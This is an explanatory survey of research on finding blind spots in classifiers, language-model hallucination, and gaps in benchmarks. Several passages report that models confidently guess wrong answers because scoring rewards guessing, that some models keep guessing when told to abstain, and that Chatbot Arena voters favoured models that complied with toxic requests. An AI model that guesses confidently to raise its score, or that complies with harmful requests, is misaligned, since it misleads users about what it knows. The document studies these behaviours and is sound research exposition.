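PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, uses the classifier's own internal representation of each image instead of an outside model such as CLIP. It compresses that representation to two coordinates with scvis, a tool biologists use to identify cell types, which also involves finding small groups in complicated data. PlaneSpot then adds the classifier's confidence as a third coordinate and looks for clusters.

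It ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A cluster of 40 images with 30 errors scores 0.75 × 30 = 22.5, so it ranks above a cluster of 10 images that are all misclassified, which scores 1 × 10 = 10.

A search that relies on the classifier's own representation may not separate images by a feature the classifier ignores. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on classifiers trained on photographs, outside embeddings beat the classifier's own by nearly 15 percentage points on average. The gap was much smaller for misleading associations, probably because a classifier that relies on a feature has to represent it.

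### SpotCheck

In Domino's test, as in any test on real data, a slice that matches no known blind spot could be a false alarm or a real blind spot that nobody had found before. SpotCheck, a test by Plumb and colleagues, removes that doubt because it uses pictures of simple shapes in which the researchers control every feature.

Six to eight features vary in each SpotCheck dataset, such as whether there is a circle, whether the square is blue or orange and whether the background is plain or speckled. The researchers mislabeled training pictures with one to three combinations of these features, so that a classifier trained to detect squares would fail on pictures with those combinations. One such blind spot might cover pictures with a speckled background, an orange striped square and orange text. The classifiers made almost no errors on other pictures, so they could have had few, if any, other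 blind spots.

The researchers scored each search method by two rules. A reported group matches a blind spot if at least 80% of the group's pictures belong to that blind spot. The method has found a blind spot if the groups that match it together contain at least 80% of the blind spot's pictures.

Suppose a blind spot contains 100 pictures and a method reports three groups. The first has 50 pictures, 45 of them from the blind spot. The second has 45 pictures, 40 of them from the blind spot and not in the first group. Both groups match the blind spot, and together they contain 85 of its 100 pictures, so the method has found it. Only 30 of the third group's 60 pictures come from the blind spot, so the group counts as a false discovery if it matches no other blind spot, even though it overlaps with this one.

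Plumb and colleagues ran PlaneSpot, Domino and two older methods, Spotlight and Barlow, on 100 combinations of dataset and classifier. Spotlight searches the classifier's own representation for regions with many errors, while Barlow splits the images with a decision tree. The table also gives results for real photographs, for which the researchers lowered both 80% thresholds to 50%.

| Method | Blind spots found, synthetic pictures | Reported groups that matched none, synthetic pictures | Planted blind spots found, photographs |
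|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

The figures for false discoveries are probably too low because they leave out every run in which a method found no blind spots, even if all the groups it reported were wrong. This favors Barlow most, since it found the fewest blind spots.

When a classifier had more blind spots, all four methods found a smaller share of them and made more false discoveries. Many of the failures came from merging two or more blind spots into one group. Earlier tests had mostly used classifiers with a single planted blind spot, so their results may have been too optimistic.

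Narrow blind spots were also harder to find for every method except Spotlight. A blind spot defined by seven features covers fewer pictures than one defined by five, and a small cluster is easy to overlook. All the methods did worse on blind spots that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. Domino and Barlow, which take their representations from other models, were more sensitive to the kind of feature that defined a blind spot than PlaneSpot and Spotlight were.

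The methods' settings are also hard to choose. The researchers tuned each method on 20 extra classifiers whose blind spots they knew, which a developer with an ordinary classifier can't do. Two settings of Spotlight did equally well on average but differed in how well they found broad and narrow blind spots, so even one classifier may have no single best setting.

For the check on real photographs, Plumb and colleagues used COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labels for the objects in them. To create blind spots in a classifier that detects animals, for instance, they mislabelled all the training photographs of zebras, or of elephants with people. This method was less reliable than it had been with synthetic pictures. Only 65 of the 90 classifiers learned all the intended blind spots, and the researchers left out the other 25. Classifiers failed to learn narrow blind spots more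 often when there were several, so those that remained had more of the broad, easy ones.

On photographs, blind spots were still harder to find when they were narrow or when the classifier had several. But Domino moved ahead of Spotlight. According to further tests, this was partly due to CLIP, whose training data probably resembled COCO's photographs more than drawings of squares. SpotCheck is therefore better evidence of what makes blind spots hard to find than of which method to use on a given set of photographs.

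### What people conclude from a slice

A slice is only a set of images. Before a developer can collect better data, someone has to decide what the images have in common and whether the classifier fails on all images of that kind. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people make these two judgments.

The researchers trained a classifier on COCO without planting any errors. They used Domino and PlaneSpot to find slices of photographs of aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For comparison, they made other sets by picking the classifier's errors at random. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 20 photographs from each of 12 sets and wrote down what kind of photograph they thought the classifier had trouble with. They did not know which method had produced each set.

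To check a description such as "broccoli on pizza", the researchers collected up to 40 matching photographs and measured how often the classifier recognised the object. They counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical photographs of that object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

Of the descriptions based on random errors, 35% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the testable descriptions would have led a developer to look for a problem that didn't exist or was smaller than the researchers' cut-off.

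PlaneSpot had found more of the planted blind spots in COCO, but Domino did better in this study. The study was small, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. The two tests also measured different things, since Plumb and colleagues required a method to recover at least half of a planted blind spot, whereas in this study a slice only had to lead someone to a true description.

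The students found slices from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted more of the photographs, about 13 out of 20 compared with 9. But descriptions that fitted well were no more likely to be correct. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the algorithms' slices. Earlier researchers had often treated similarity between the images in a slice as a sign of success.

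Plumb and colleagues give an example of a convincing but misleading slice. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A search for errors may return only the other 10%. Every photograph in the slice then shows zebras with people and is misclassified, so the classifier appears to always fail on such scenes.

The three students who described each slice also often disagreed. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of the algorithms' slices, and all three descriptions differed for 30% of them. Johnson and colleagues suggest tools that would let people test a description immediately, particularly by showing them photographs that fit the description but that the classifier labels correctly.

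### Language models and the limits of the pool

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. SpotCheck and the human study both used ResNet-18, a small image classifier from 2016, so their percentages are a poor guide to how well the same methods would work on current models. Researchers now also look for weak areas in language models, sometimes using concepts read from the models' internal activity.

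Language models can also explain a classifier's errors in their own words, whereas Domino has to choose from a fixed list of phrases. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots*, compared GPT-3.5 with paid online workers at this task. The researchers produced confident errors by making small changes to sentences, such as replacing "sad" with "dejected", until a text classifier changed its answer. GPT-3.5 or a worker then suggested a general cause, such as trouble with less common words, and wrote a new training example to address it. GPT-3.5 and the workers also proposed weaknesses that no known error had revealed.

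After the researchers retrained classifiers on the new examples, confident errors fell by an average of 19.5% with GPT-3.5's examples and 16.8% with the workers'. Accuracy stayed the same, and GPT-3.5's examples cost less than a tenth as much as the workers'. The drop in errors doesn't show that the explanations were right, because an example can improve a classifier even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

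Slice discovery can't find errors on kinds of examples missing from the data it searches, but inventing new examples can. Plumb and colleagues, for instance, define a blind spot as a subset of the images that the search method receives. Entrants in CATS4ML were similarly limited to pictures from Open Images. *Beat the Machine* allowed any page on the web, but players still had to think of looking for it. Lakkaraju and colleagues could find the misclassified white dogs because their search pool included white dogs, although the training data did not. If all the dogs in the pool had been black, as in the training data, the algorithm could have used all its queries without finding that error.

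## Whether a language model knows what its training data lacked

Slice discovery can only find errors among the inputs it searches. A language model has no fixed pool of inputs, since users can ask about people and events that its training data never mentioned. If the model could recognise those questions, it could flag its own blind spots as they came up. Often it instead produces a plausible falsehood, called a hallucination, which is an unknown unknown when the model is confident in it.

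Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew the date. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

### Estimating what the text never mentioned

Pretraining adjusts a language model until it assigns high probability to the text in a huge collection, producing a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining leads to false statements even if every sentence in the collection is true.

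Kalai and colleagues build their argument on the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. For a text with N statements of people's birthdays, each drawn independently from the same source, it estimates the probability that the next statement from that source will be about somebody the text has not mentioned. The method is to hide each statement in turn and look for its person in the rest of the text. The search fails only if that person appears exactly once in the full text, so the failure rate is the number of people who appear once, divided by N. Kalai and colleagues call this the singleton rate.

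The algebra is short. If any given statement has probability p of being about a certain person, the chance that the person appears exactly once among N statements is N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1). Adding this up over everyone and dividing by N gives:

average singleton rate = sum over all people of p × (1 − p)^(N−1)

Each term is also the chance that the first N − 1 statements don't mention the person and the next one does. So, on average, the singleton rate equals the chance that the statement after the first N − 1 mentions someone new. The chance of a new person after all N statements is lower by less than 1/N.

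Kalai and colleagues use the example of a text in which 20% of birthday facts appear once. Suppose the text has 1,000 birthday statements. Ten celebrities account for 600 of them, another 100 people have two each, and 200 people have one each. The singleton rate is the share of statements about people who appear only once, which is 200/1,000, or 20%, so about one in five further statements would be about somebody new. The share of people who appear only once is much higher, at 200 of 310, or 65%.

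Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. If the model gives dates as readily as the text does, it will be wrong about almost all of the new people, which comes to roughly 199 of every 1,000 answers. The formal version of this bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

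W is the number of wrong answers for each question, 364 for birthdays, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The third term makes the bound useless for small collections. With 1,000 statements it is about 2.4, and a singleton rate can't exceed 1. With 100 million statements and the same 20% singleton rate, the second and third terms together subtract only 2 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model would have an error rate of about 20% or less in this case, so the bound is close to the best possible.

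A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The δ in the formula is a looser check. It takes the statements the model gives more than a certain probability, adds up those probabilities, and compares the total with how often such statements occur in real text. If the model gave them 80% of its probability and they made up only 70% of the text, scaling their probabilities down would improve the fit. Pretraining tends to make that adjustment, so δ is usually small for base models. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but the text mostly gives dates, so its δ would be close to 1 and the bound would fall below zero.

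The birthday bound is one case of a more general result. It concerns a test in which true statements are mixed with an equal number of random falsehoods, and each is classified as true if the model gives it more than a set probability. The model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its error rate on this test, less small corrections like those above. Anything that makes true statements hard to recognise therefore produces false ones, including a model that is too weak for the task. A singleton count would not predict errors caused by a weak model. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts letters reliably.

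Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), for a setting without questions or "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) separates that work's claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from its claim that the hallucination rate roughly matches the share of facts the model has not seen. Without an extra assumption about the facts' probabilities, the 2023 bound becomes vacuous once the training collection is large enough relative to the number of unseen facts.

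The Good-Turing estimate relies on repetition within the text, so it needs no outside list. Similarly, researchers use the overlap between reviewers' findings to estimate how many defects the whole group missed. Anyone with the training text could count the items that appear only once in each category, such as birthdays, court cases or article titles, to see where a base model is likely to invent things.

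However, the count assumes independent draws, and websites copy one another. If a hundred sites repeat one obituary, the birthday in it is no longer a singleton and the estimate falls, although the text covers no more people than before. The estimate also covers only what the same source would mention next, so a person nobody writes about adds nothing to it, however many users ask about them.

### Rewarding guesses

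The bound doesn't apply to a model that has learned to abstain. Kalai and colleagues note that a system with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid hallucination altogether by replying "I don't know" to everything else. They also argue that assistants still guess after post-training because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score.

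Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. Model A responds "I don't know" to the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets four of them right.

| Points lost per wrong answer | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 3 | 60 | −44 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, nine of which marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores answers from 1 to 10 using a rubric whose wording suggests that an admission of ignorance could score below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

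"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding a confidence threshold, t, to the instructions of existing benchmarks. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability q of being right, its expected score from answering is q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if q is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula.) Several school and university entrance exams penalise wrong answers, or used to.

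One objection is that the argument shows only what a model would do if its sole aim were a high score, not how closely developers' training follows benchmark scores. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from tests of 20 models on 20 datasets, which include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in reasoning made models worse at it, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the fields that such training targets. Rewards for correct final answers could explain this decline, but the comparison does not separate their effect from that of other changes in training.

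Penalties are also hard to set. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which varies with the user and the use. Under their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know"), a date that is one day off counts the same as an invented one. The categories also fit short factual questions better than a biography, which may contain dozens of true and false claims. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises its expected score when the search finds nothing.

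### Scores for knowing and for abstaining

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, deducts one point for each wrong answer. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, dropped ambiguous ones and tried them on existing models to make sure they were hard. The models being tested get no search tools and are told that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

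A grader, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The grader would mark "24.8" correct, "25" partially correct and "28.0" incorrect, and would count an admission of uncertainty as not attempted. The test has two main measures:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ all questions not answered correctly

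At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. The table compares some of them with models from 2026. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two in their row.

| Model | Test version | Correct (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.0 | 16 | 26 | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1.0 | 39 | 81 | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1.0 | 36 | about 49 | 4.8 |
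| Claude Fable 5 | 1.0 | 65.4 | 63.6 | about 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0 | 67.2 | 72.6 | about 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79 | about 57 | 67 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku gave less than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 but got a better net score because it guessed less. GPT-5 had the same instruction to abstain when unsure, so telling a model to abstain is evidently not enough to prevent guessing. This is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' explanation, since one line of instructions may not undo a habit learned in training.

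The models of 2026 know far more than earlier ones, but their willingness to abstain has not improved as much. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Claude Fable 5 but also guessed more often when it didn't know, so the two effects cancelled out. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, but when it failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. The new version omits questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the old one.

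Some other models abstain much more reliably. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have hallucination rates of 4% on the new version. Neither has one of the three highest net scores, so neither can have answered more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has a rate of 8%, so a model doesn't need broad knowledge to avoid guessing. The hallucination rate on its own is a poor guide to usefulness, because a model that never answered anything would have a rate of 0%.

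The net score has a milder form of the same weakness. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that abstained from every question would score zero, which would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models at launch. The most cautious of the 36 still attempted 42% of the questions.

Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the latest AA-Omniscience scores. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps others private, and across 86 models the average net scores on the two sets differed by 0.2 points. But a wrong answer doesn't show that the training data lacked the fact. The questions come from published sources, and fewer than 2% of the original ones became answerable only in 2025, so a model may have seen a fact in training and failed to retain it. AA-Omniscience therefore tests whether a model recognises what it can't recall, which may include facts that were in its training data.

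### Signals inside the model

A model that guesses may still have an internal sign that a name is unfamiliar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, using facts from the database Wikidata. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

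The researchers then examined the models' internal activity with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites the long list of numbers inside a model as a combination of a few features, picked from thousands. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name. For each feature, the researchers calculated the difference between how often it was active on known entities and how often it was active on unknown ones. To find features that worked on every type of entity, they ranked each feature by its worst result across the four types. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random text.

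The search found some features that respond to known entities and others that respond to unknown ones, mostly in the network's middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, the known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

To find out whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the chat version of each model answered questions. In the smaller Gemma model, strengthening the unknown-entity feature raised the refusal rate on 100 questions about unknown entities to nearly 100%. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, and strengthening the known-entity feature reduced them slightly. In one example, the model declined to answer a question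 about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but invented an answer once the researchers strengthened the known-entity feature.

The researchers had found these features in the base model, before it was trained to refuse, so post-training seems to have repurposed an existing signal. The unknown-entity feature also weakens recall by reducing attention to the name in the later parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about it. The interventions were strong, roughly twice the size of the internal activity they altered, and they had less effect on the larger Gemma model and on Llama.

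The signal has limits. When the researchers asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. The features also concern the entity as a whole, so a model may recognise a player without knowing where that player was born. The features would probably separate known from unknown entities less cleanly in ordinary questions, because the researchers left out half-known entities.

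Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for a second signal that would predict whether an answer was about to be wrong. The best feature they found in an earlier small Gemma chat model is also active on phrases such as "remains under investigation". Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the feature would rank them correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is useful as a warning but would miss many errors. The test also left out basketball players, because the model refused nearly every question about them.

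*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in reasoning models, which internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain from the unsolvable ones. Better use of these internal signals might therefore reduce guessing without new training data.

### From one question to a list of gaps

In all these experiments, somebody else supplies the question. Listing what the training data lacks is harder, because a model can't name a person who never appears in that data. At best it could name kinds of missing facts, such as events after its training ended or the birthdays of obscure people.

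The evidence on this task is mostly indirect. Ferrando and colleagues tested their features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity features less often. Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to testing a gap in the data itself, although some titles may have appeared in the training text anyway. But the researchers used known release dates to choose the songs, and the models only responded to the titles they were given.

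The same approach could produce a list of gaps if a researcher supplied the candidates. For example, the researcher could run the name of every winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics through the model and collect those that activated the unknown-entity feature. The list would cover only the names supplied, and it would repeat any mistakes the feature made. AA-Omniscience can likewise show that a model is weak in law or health only because Artificial Analysis chose to test those subjects. The Good-Turing estimate, by contrast, gives the size of the gap but doesn't identify what is missing.

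Lippmann and colleagues had GPT-3.5 propose a text classifier's weaknesses, including ones that no known error had revealed. This came closer to unprompted listing, but it didn't test whether GPT-3.5 could identify gaps in its own training data. Gemma 2's "yes" answers about entities it didn't know are a reason to check any list of gaps that a model gives for itself. Gemma 2 is a small model from 2024, though, and current models may do better.

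## Measuring what benchmarks leave out with a model's own concepts

Researchers can use a language model's internal features as a checklist for finding a benchmark's blind spots, even if the model can't list its own. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Competency Gaps, which looks for concepts that a benchmark barely includes (benchmark gaps) and concepts on which a model performs badly (model gaps).

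### Turning features into a list of concepts

The checklist comes from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Ferrando and colleagues used to find features for familiar and unfamiliar names. Training penalises the network for using many features at once, so only a few are active for any one token (a word or part of a word).

The features start out without names, so another language model reads the passages on which each feature is most active and writes a label for it, such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions". Bohacek and colleagues call each labelled feature a concept. Their lists had about 45,000 concepts for Llama 3.1 8B and 16,000 for the smaller Gemma 2 2B.

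### Scoring coverage and performance

For each question in a benchmark, the method averages a concept's activation over all the tokens, so that long questions don't count for more. It then adds up these averages over the whole benchmark and compares the total with that of a typical concept:

coverage = concept's total activation ÷ average total activation of all concepts

This kind of coverage is a concept's total divided by the average total, so it can exceed 1, unlike the share of Nobel laureates in a database. Suppose a model had four concepts, with totals of 100 for arithmetic, 40 for dates, 12 for refusals and 8 for contract law. The average is 40, so coverage is 12/40 = 0.3 for refusals and 100/40 = 2.5 for arithmetic.

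For a suite of benchmarks, the method averages a concept's coverage across them. If nine other benchmarks never activated the refusal concept, its coverage in the suite of ten would be 0.03. Bohacek and colleagues class a concept as missing if its coverage is almost exactly zero. They call the lowest tenth of the remaining concepts underrepresented, so even an excellent suite would have some. The formula also doesn't adjust for features that always activate weakly, so these could look rare even when their subject is common.

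The second formula measures how well the model does on a concept. It is an average of the model's scores that gives more weight to questions where the concept is more active:

performance = sum of (score × activation) ÷ sum of activations

Suppose the refusal concept's total of 12 comes from three questions, with activations of 6, 4 and 2. If the model gets the first question wrong and the other two right, its performance on refusals is (0 × 6 + 1 × 4 + 1 × 2) ÷ 12 = 0.5, although it answered two-thirds of the questions correctly.

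### What the benchmarks lacked

Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. Of Llama's concepts, 314 (less than 1%) were missing from all ten benchmarks, including explaining the assistant's own limitations, asking for more information and complying with regulations. Discussion of English Premier League football was among the best-covered concepts, and keeping professional boundaries in a roleplay was among the worst covered.

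Every benchmark except Vectara, a test of factual accuracy, lacked at least 30% of the concepts. Some of these gaps are harmless, because a mathematics test doesn't need to cover recipes or football.

Two things partly explain why the benchmarks cover refusals and discussion about the AI itself so thinly. None of the ten benchmarks mainly tests whether a model declines harmful requests, so a different suite might have covered refusals well. The researchers also normally applied the method only to the questions, so concepts about the assistant's replies had little chance to activate. However, when they included the replies in an analysis of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, rejecting inappropriate requests was still among the least-covered concepts.

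The researchers also used Qwen3-4B to examine some better-known benchmarks. In SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects, compilation and computer security were among the most underrepresented concepts. None of the 12 projects in the benchmark is a compiler or a security tool, which supports the finding.

MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, provided a more direct check. The concepts for Cuba and military conflict almost never appeared together in its questions, nor did those for historical events and the Middle East. The researchers took these as hints that MMLU had no questions on the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab Spring, and they report that a keyword search and a manual review found none. This is good evidence for these two gaps, but it doesn't show how many other hints would have been wrong.

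### Choosing the gaps that matter

A list of thousands of absent concepts is too long to be useful, and most of them don't belong in the benchmark. Bohacek and colleagues therefore give a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the list and a definition of the benchmark, and ask it to copy out only the concepts that are critical to what the benchmark is meant to test. For AGI Eval, a collection of questions from human exams, one of the selected concepts was the need to assess evidence thoroughly and objectively.

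Gemini separately classified each concept as relevant or irrelevant to each benchmark, whether or not the benchmark contained it. It labeled 34.5% of Llama's concepts relevant to Vectara but 4.9% relevant to WinoGrande, which tests whether models can identify what a pronoun refers to.

This filtering adds a second reference, Gemini's judgment of what a benchmark should contain. The researchers inspected examples by hand but report no error rate for the filter. The filter also relies on the feature labels, so a badly labelled feature can produce a convincing false alarm.

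One unfiltered flag, based on the concepts of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, marked "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry" as missing from the ten benchmarks. But one of the ten is MATH, a set of competition problems that includes trigonometry. Either the feature failed to respond to those problems or its label was wrong. A flag therefore shows only that a feature stayed inactive, and someone still has to check the questions to see whether the concept is missing.

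### Testing the method

To see whether the scores depended on a few questions, Bohacek and colleagues repeated the Llama analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the questions in every benchmark. The standard deviation was 0.025 for coverage scores and 0.014 for performance scores. A deviation of 0.025 is small compared with a typical coverage of 1, but it could still matter for concepts with coverage close to zero.

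The researchers also analysed Llama's results using Gemma's concepts. The overall spread of scores was similar, but individual concepts matched only loosely. For example, Llama's concept for explaining how long something takes corresponded to a broader Gemma concept for dates and number sequences. Bohacek and colleagues describe the agreement as thematic, but even the themes can depend on the dictionary. The five missing concepts they list for Gemma cover matters such as programming syntax, academic citations and repeated symbols, and none is about the AI itself.

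The method also appears to recover nearly all the weaknesses that two other tools found. One tool, garak, probes models for security and safety problems. The other, AutoDetect, uses language models to write test questions and adapt them to the tested model's weaknesses. Gemini matched each tool's categories to concepts, and the researchers counted how many categories each method flagged as weak. The totals in the last column below are calculated from their figures.

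| Model | Other tool | Categories compared | Weak according to the other tool | Of these, also weak according to Competency Gaps | All categories weak according to Competency Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | garak | 11 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | garak | 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AutoDetect | 116 | 43 | 42 | 115 |
| Gemma 2 2B | AutoDetect | 116 | 43 | 43 | 116 |

Competency Gaps flagged almost every category, so it was almost certain to catch the known weaknesses. For Llama, it flagged all 73 categories that AutoDetect had passed. Bohacek and colleagues count these as gaps that AutoDetect missed, but the flags could equally be false alarms. Outside the tools' categories, the method flagged more than 8,000 concepts for Llama and more than 10,000 for Gemma, which is well over half of Gemma's list.

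So many concepts may be flagged partly because flagging one takes very little evidence. A concept that is active in only one question scores zero if the model gets that question wrong. When listing the best and worst concepts for some of the other models, the researchers sensibly included only those active in at least five benchmarks and 50 questions.

The researchers acknowledge that a model's score on a concept can also reflect how hard the questions containing the concept are. If a concept such as multi-digit numbers appears mainly in hard questions, the model will score badly on it even if the numbers aren't what makes the questions hard.

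An experiment can separate the two explanations. Qwen3-4B had scored badly on a concept labelled "Foreign languages, names", so the researchers wrote a logic problem about two unnamed people and a second version that called them Omar and Mahmoud. The model solved the first version in eight of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. This result is suggestive, but it comes from only one problem, and the researchers didn't test a version with English names to see whether foreign names or names in general caused the drop.

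The method can find only concepts that the autoencoder has extracted from the model, and better statistics can't change that. A subject that the model doesn't represent at all will never appear on the list, so Competency Gaps is better suited to finding gaps in a benchmark than gaps in a model's training data.

### Building a tree from the questions

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes its categories from the benchmark's own questions instead of from features inside a model. In one of its examples, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of MATH's questions on combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometry.

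A language model describes the ability that each question tests, without mentioning the question's details. A second model turns each description into an embedding, and an algorithm groups similar descriptions, then splits each group into smaller ones until each contains a single question. These nested groups form a tree. Finally, a language model summarises the abilities in each group, starting from the bottom of the tree.

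To find weaknesses, EvalTree starts at the top and tests whether accuracy in each group is significantly below a threshold that the user sets. Suppose the threshold is 60%. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would get two or fewer of five questions right about 32% of the time, so a score of two out of five is little evidence of a weakness. It would get 16 or fewer of 40 right only about 1% of the time, so EvalTree would treat a group with that score as weak. EvalTree reports a group only if all its sufficiently large subgroups are also weak. If a model does badly at abstract algebra but well at basic operations, for instance, EvalTree searches the subgroups instead of reporting algebra as a whole.

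Zeng and colleagues tested EvalTree with planted weaknesses. They chose ten for each of two benchmarks and simulated the results of a model that tended to fail the matching questions. For most list lengths, EvalTree scored higher than two earlier methods at recovering the weaknesses, on a measure that combines precision and recall. The researchers also generated training examples aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had found in Llama 3.1 8B. Training on these raised the model's accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on examples aimed at mathematics in general.

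The tree also exposed a flaw in Chatbot Arena. In one group of conversations, two small models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4. Many of the requests in that group were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. This is hard to reconcile with the Competency Gaps finding that Chatbot Arena barely covers the rejection of inappropriate requests, although Competency Gaps used only conversations that involved Llama.

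EvalTree builds its tree from a benchmark's existing questions, so it can show where a model is weak but not which subjects the benchmark omits. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that takes a description of what a user needs a model to do and retrieves matching questions from more than 20 benchmark suites. Someone who wants a model to write haikus can discover that a "poetry" benchmark doesn't include any.

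### What expert reviewers found

Bean and colleagues used human experts to judge whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading AI and language-processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini cut them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

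The experts answered a fixed set of questions about what each benchmark's authors claimed to measure, where they got the tasks, how they scored them and what they concluded. Most papers had one main reviewer. A second reviewer independently assessed 46 of them, and agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Each benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks that could test an ability, so how its authors chose them affects what a score means. Only 17% of the benchmarks used any random sampling from a defined set of possible tasks, and 7% used only random sampling. By comparison, 55% relied at least partly on tasks picked deliberately to represent parts of the subject, and 46% filtered a larger collection by set rules. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

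The reviewers could also question a benchmark's claims, which a count of concepts can't do. GSM8K is a widely used set of school mathematics problems whose creators describe it as a test of reasoning but acknowledge that it also requires reading comprehension. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the two skills separately and adding reworded questions, because small changes in wording can affect a model's answers. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics but say its link to logical reasoning needs to be clearer.

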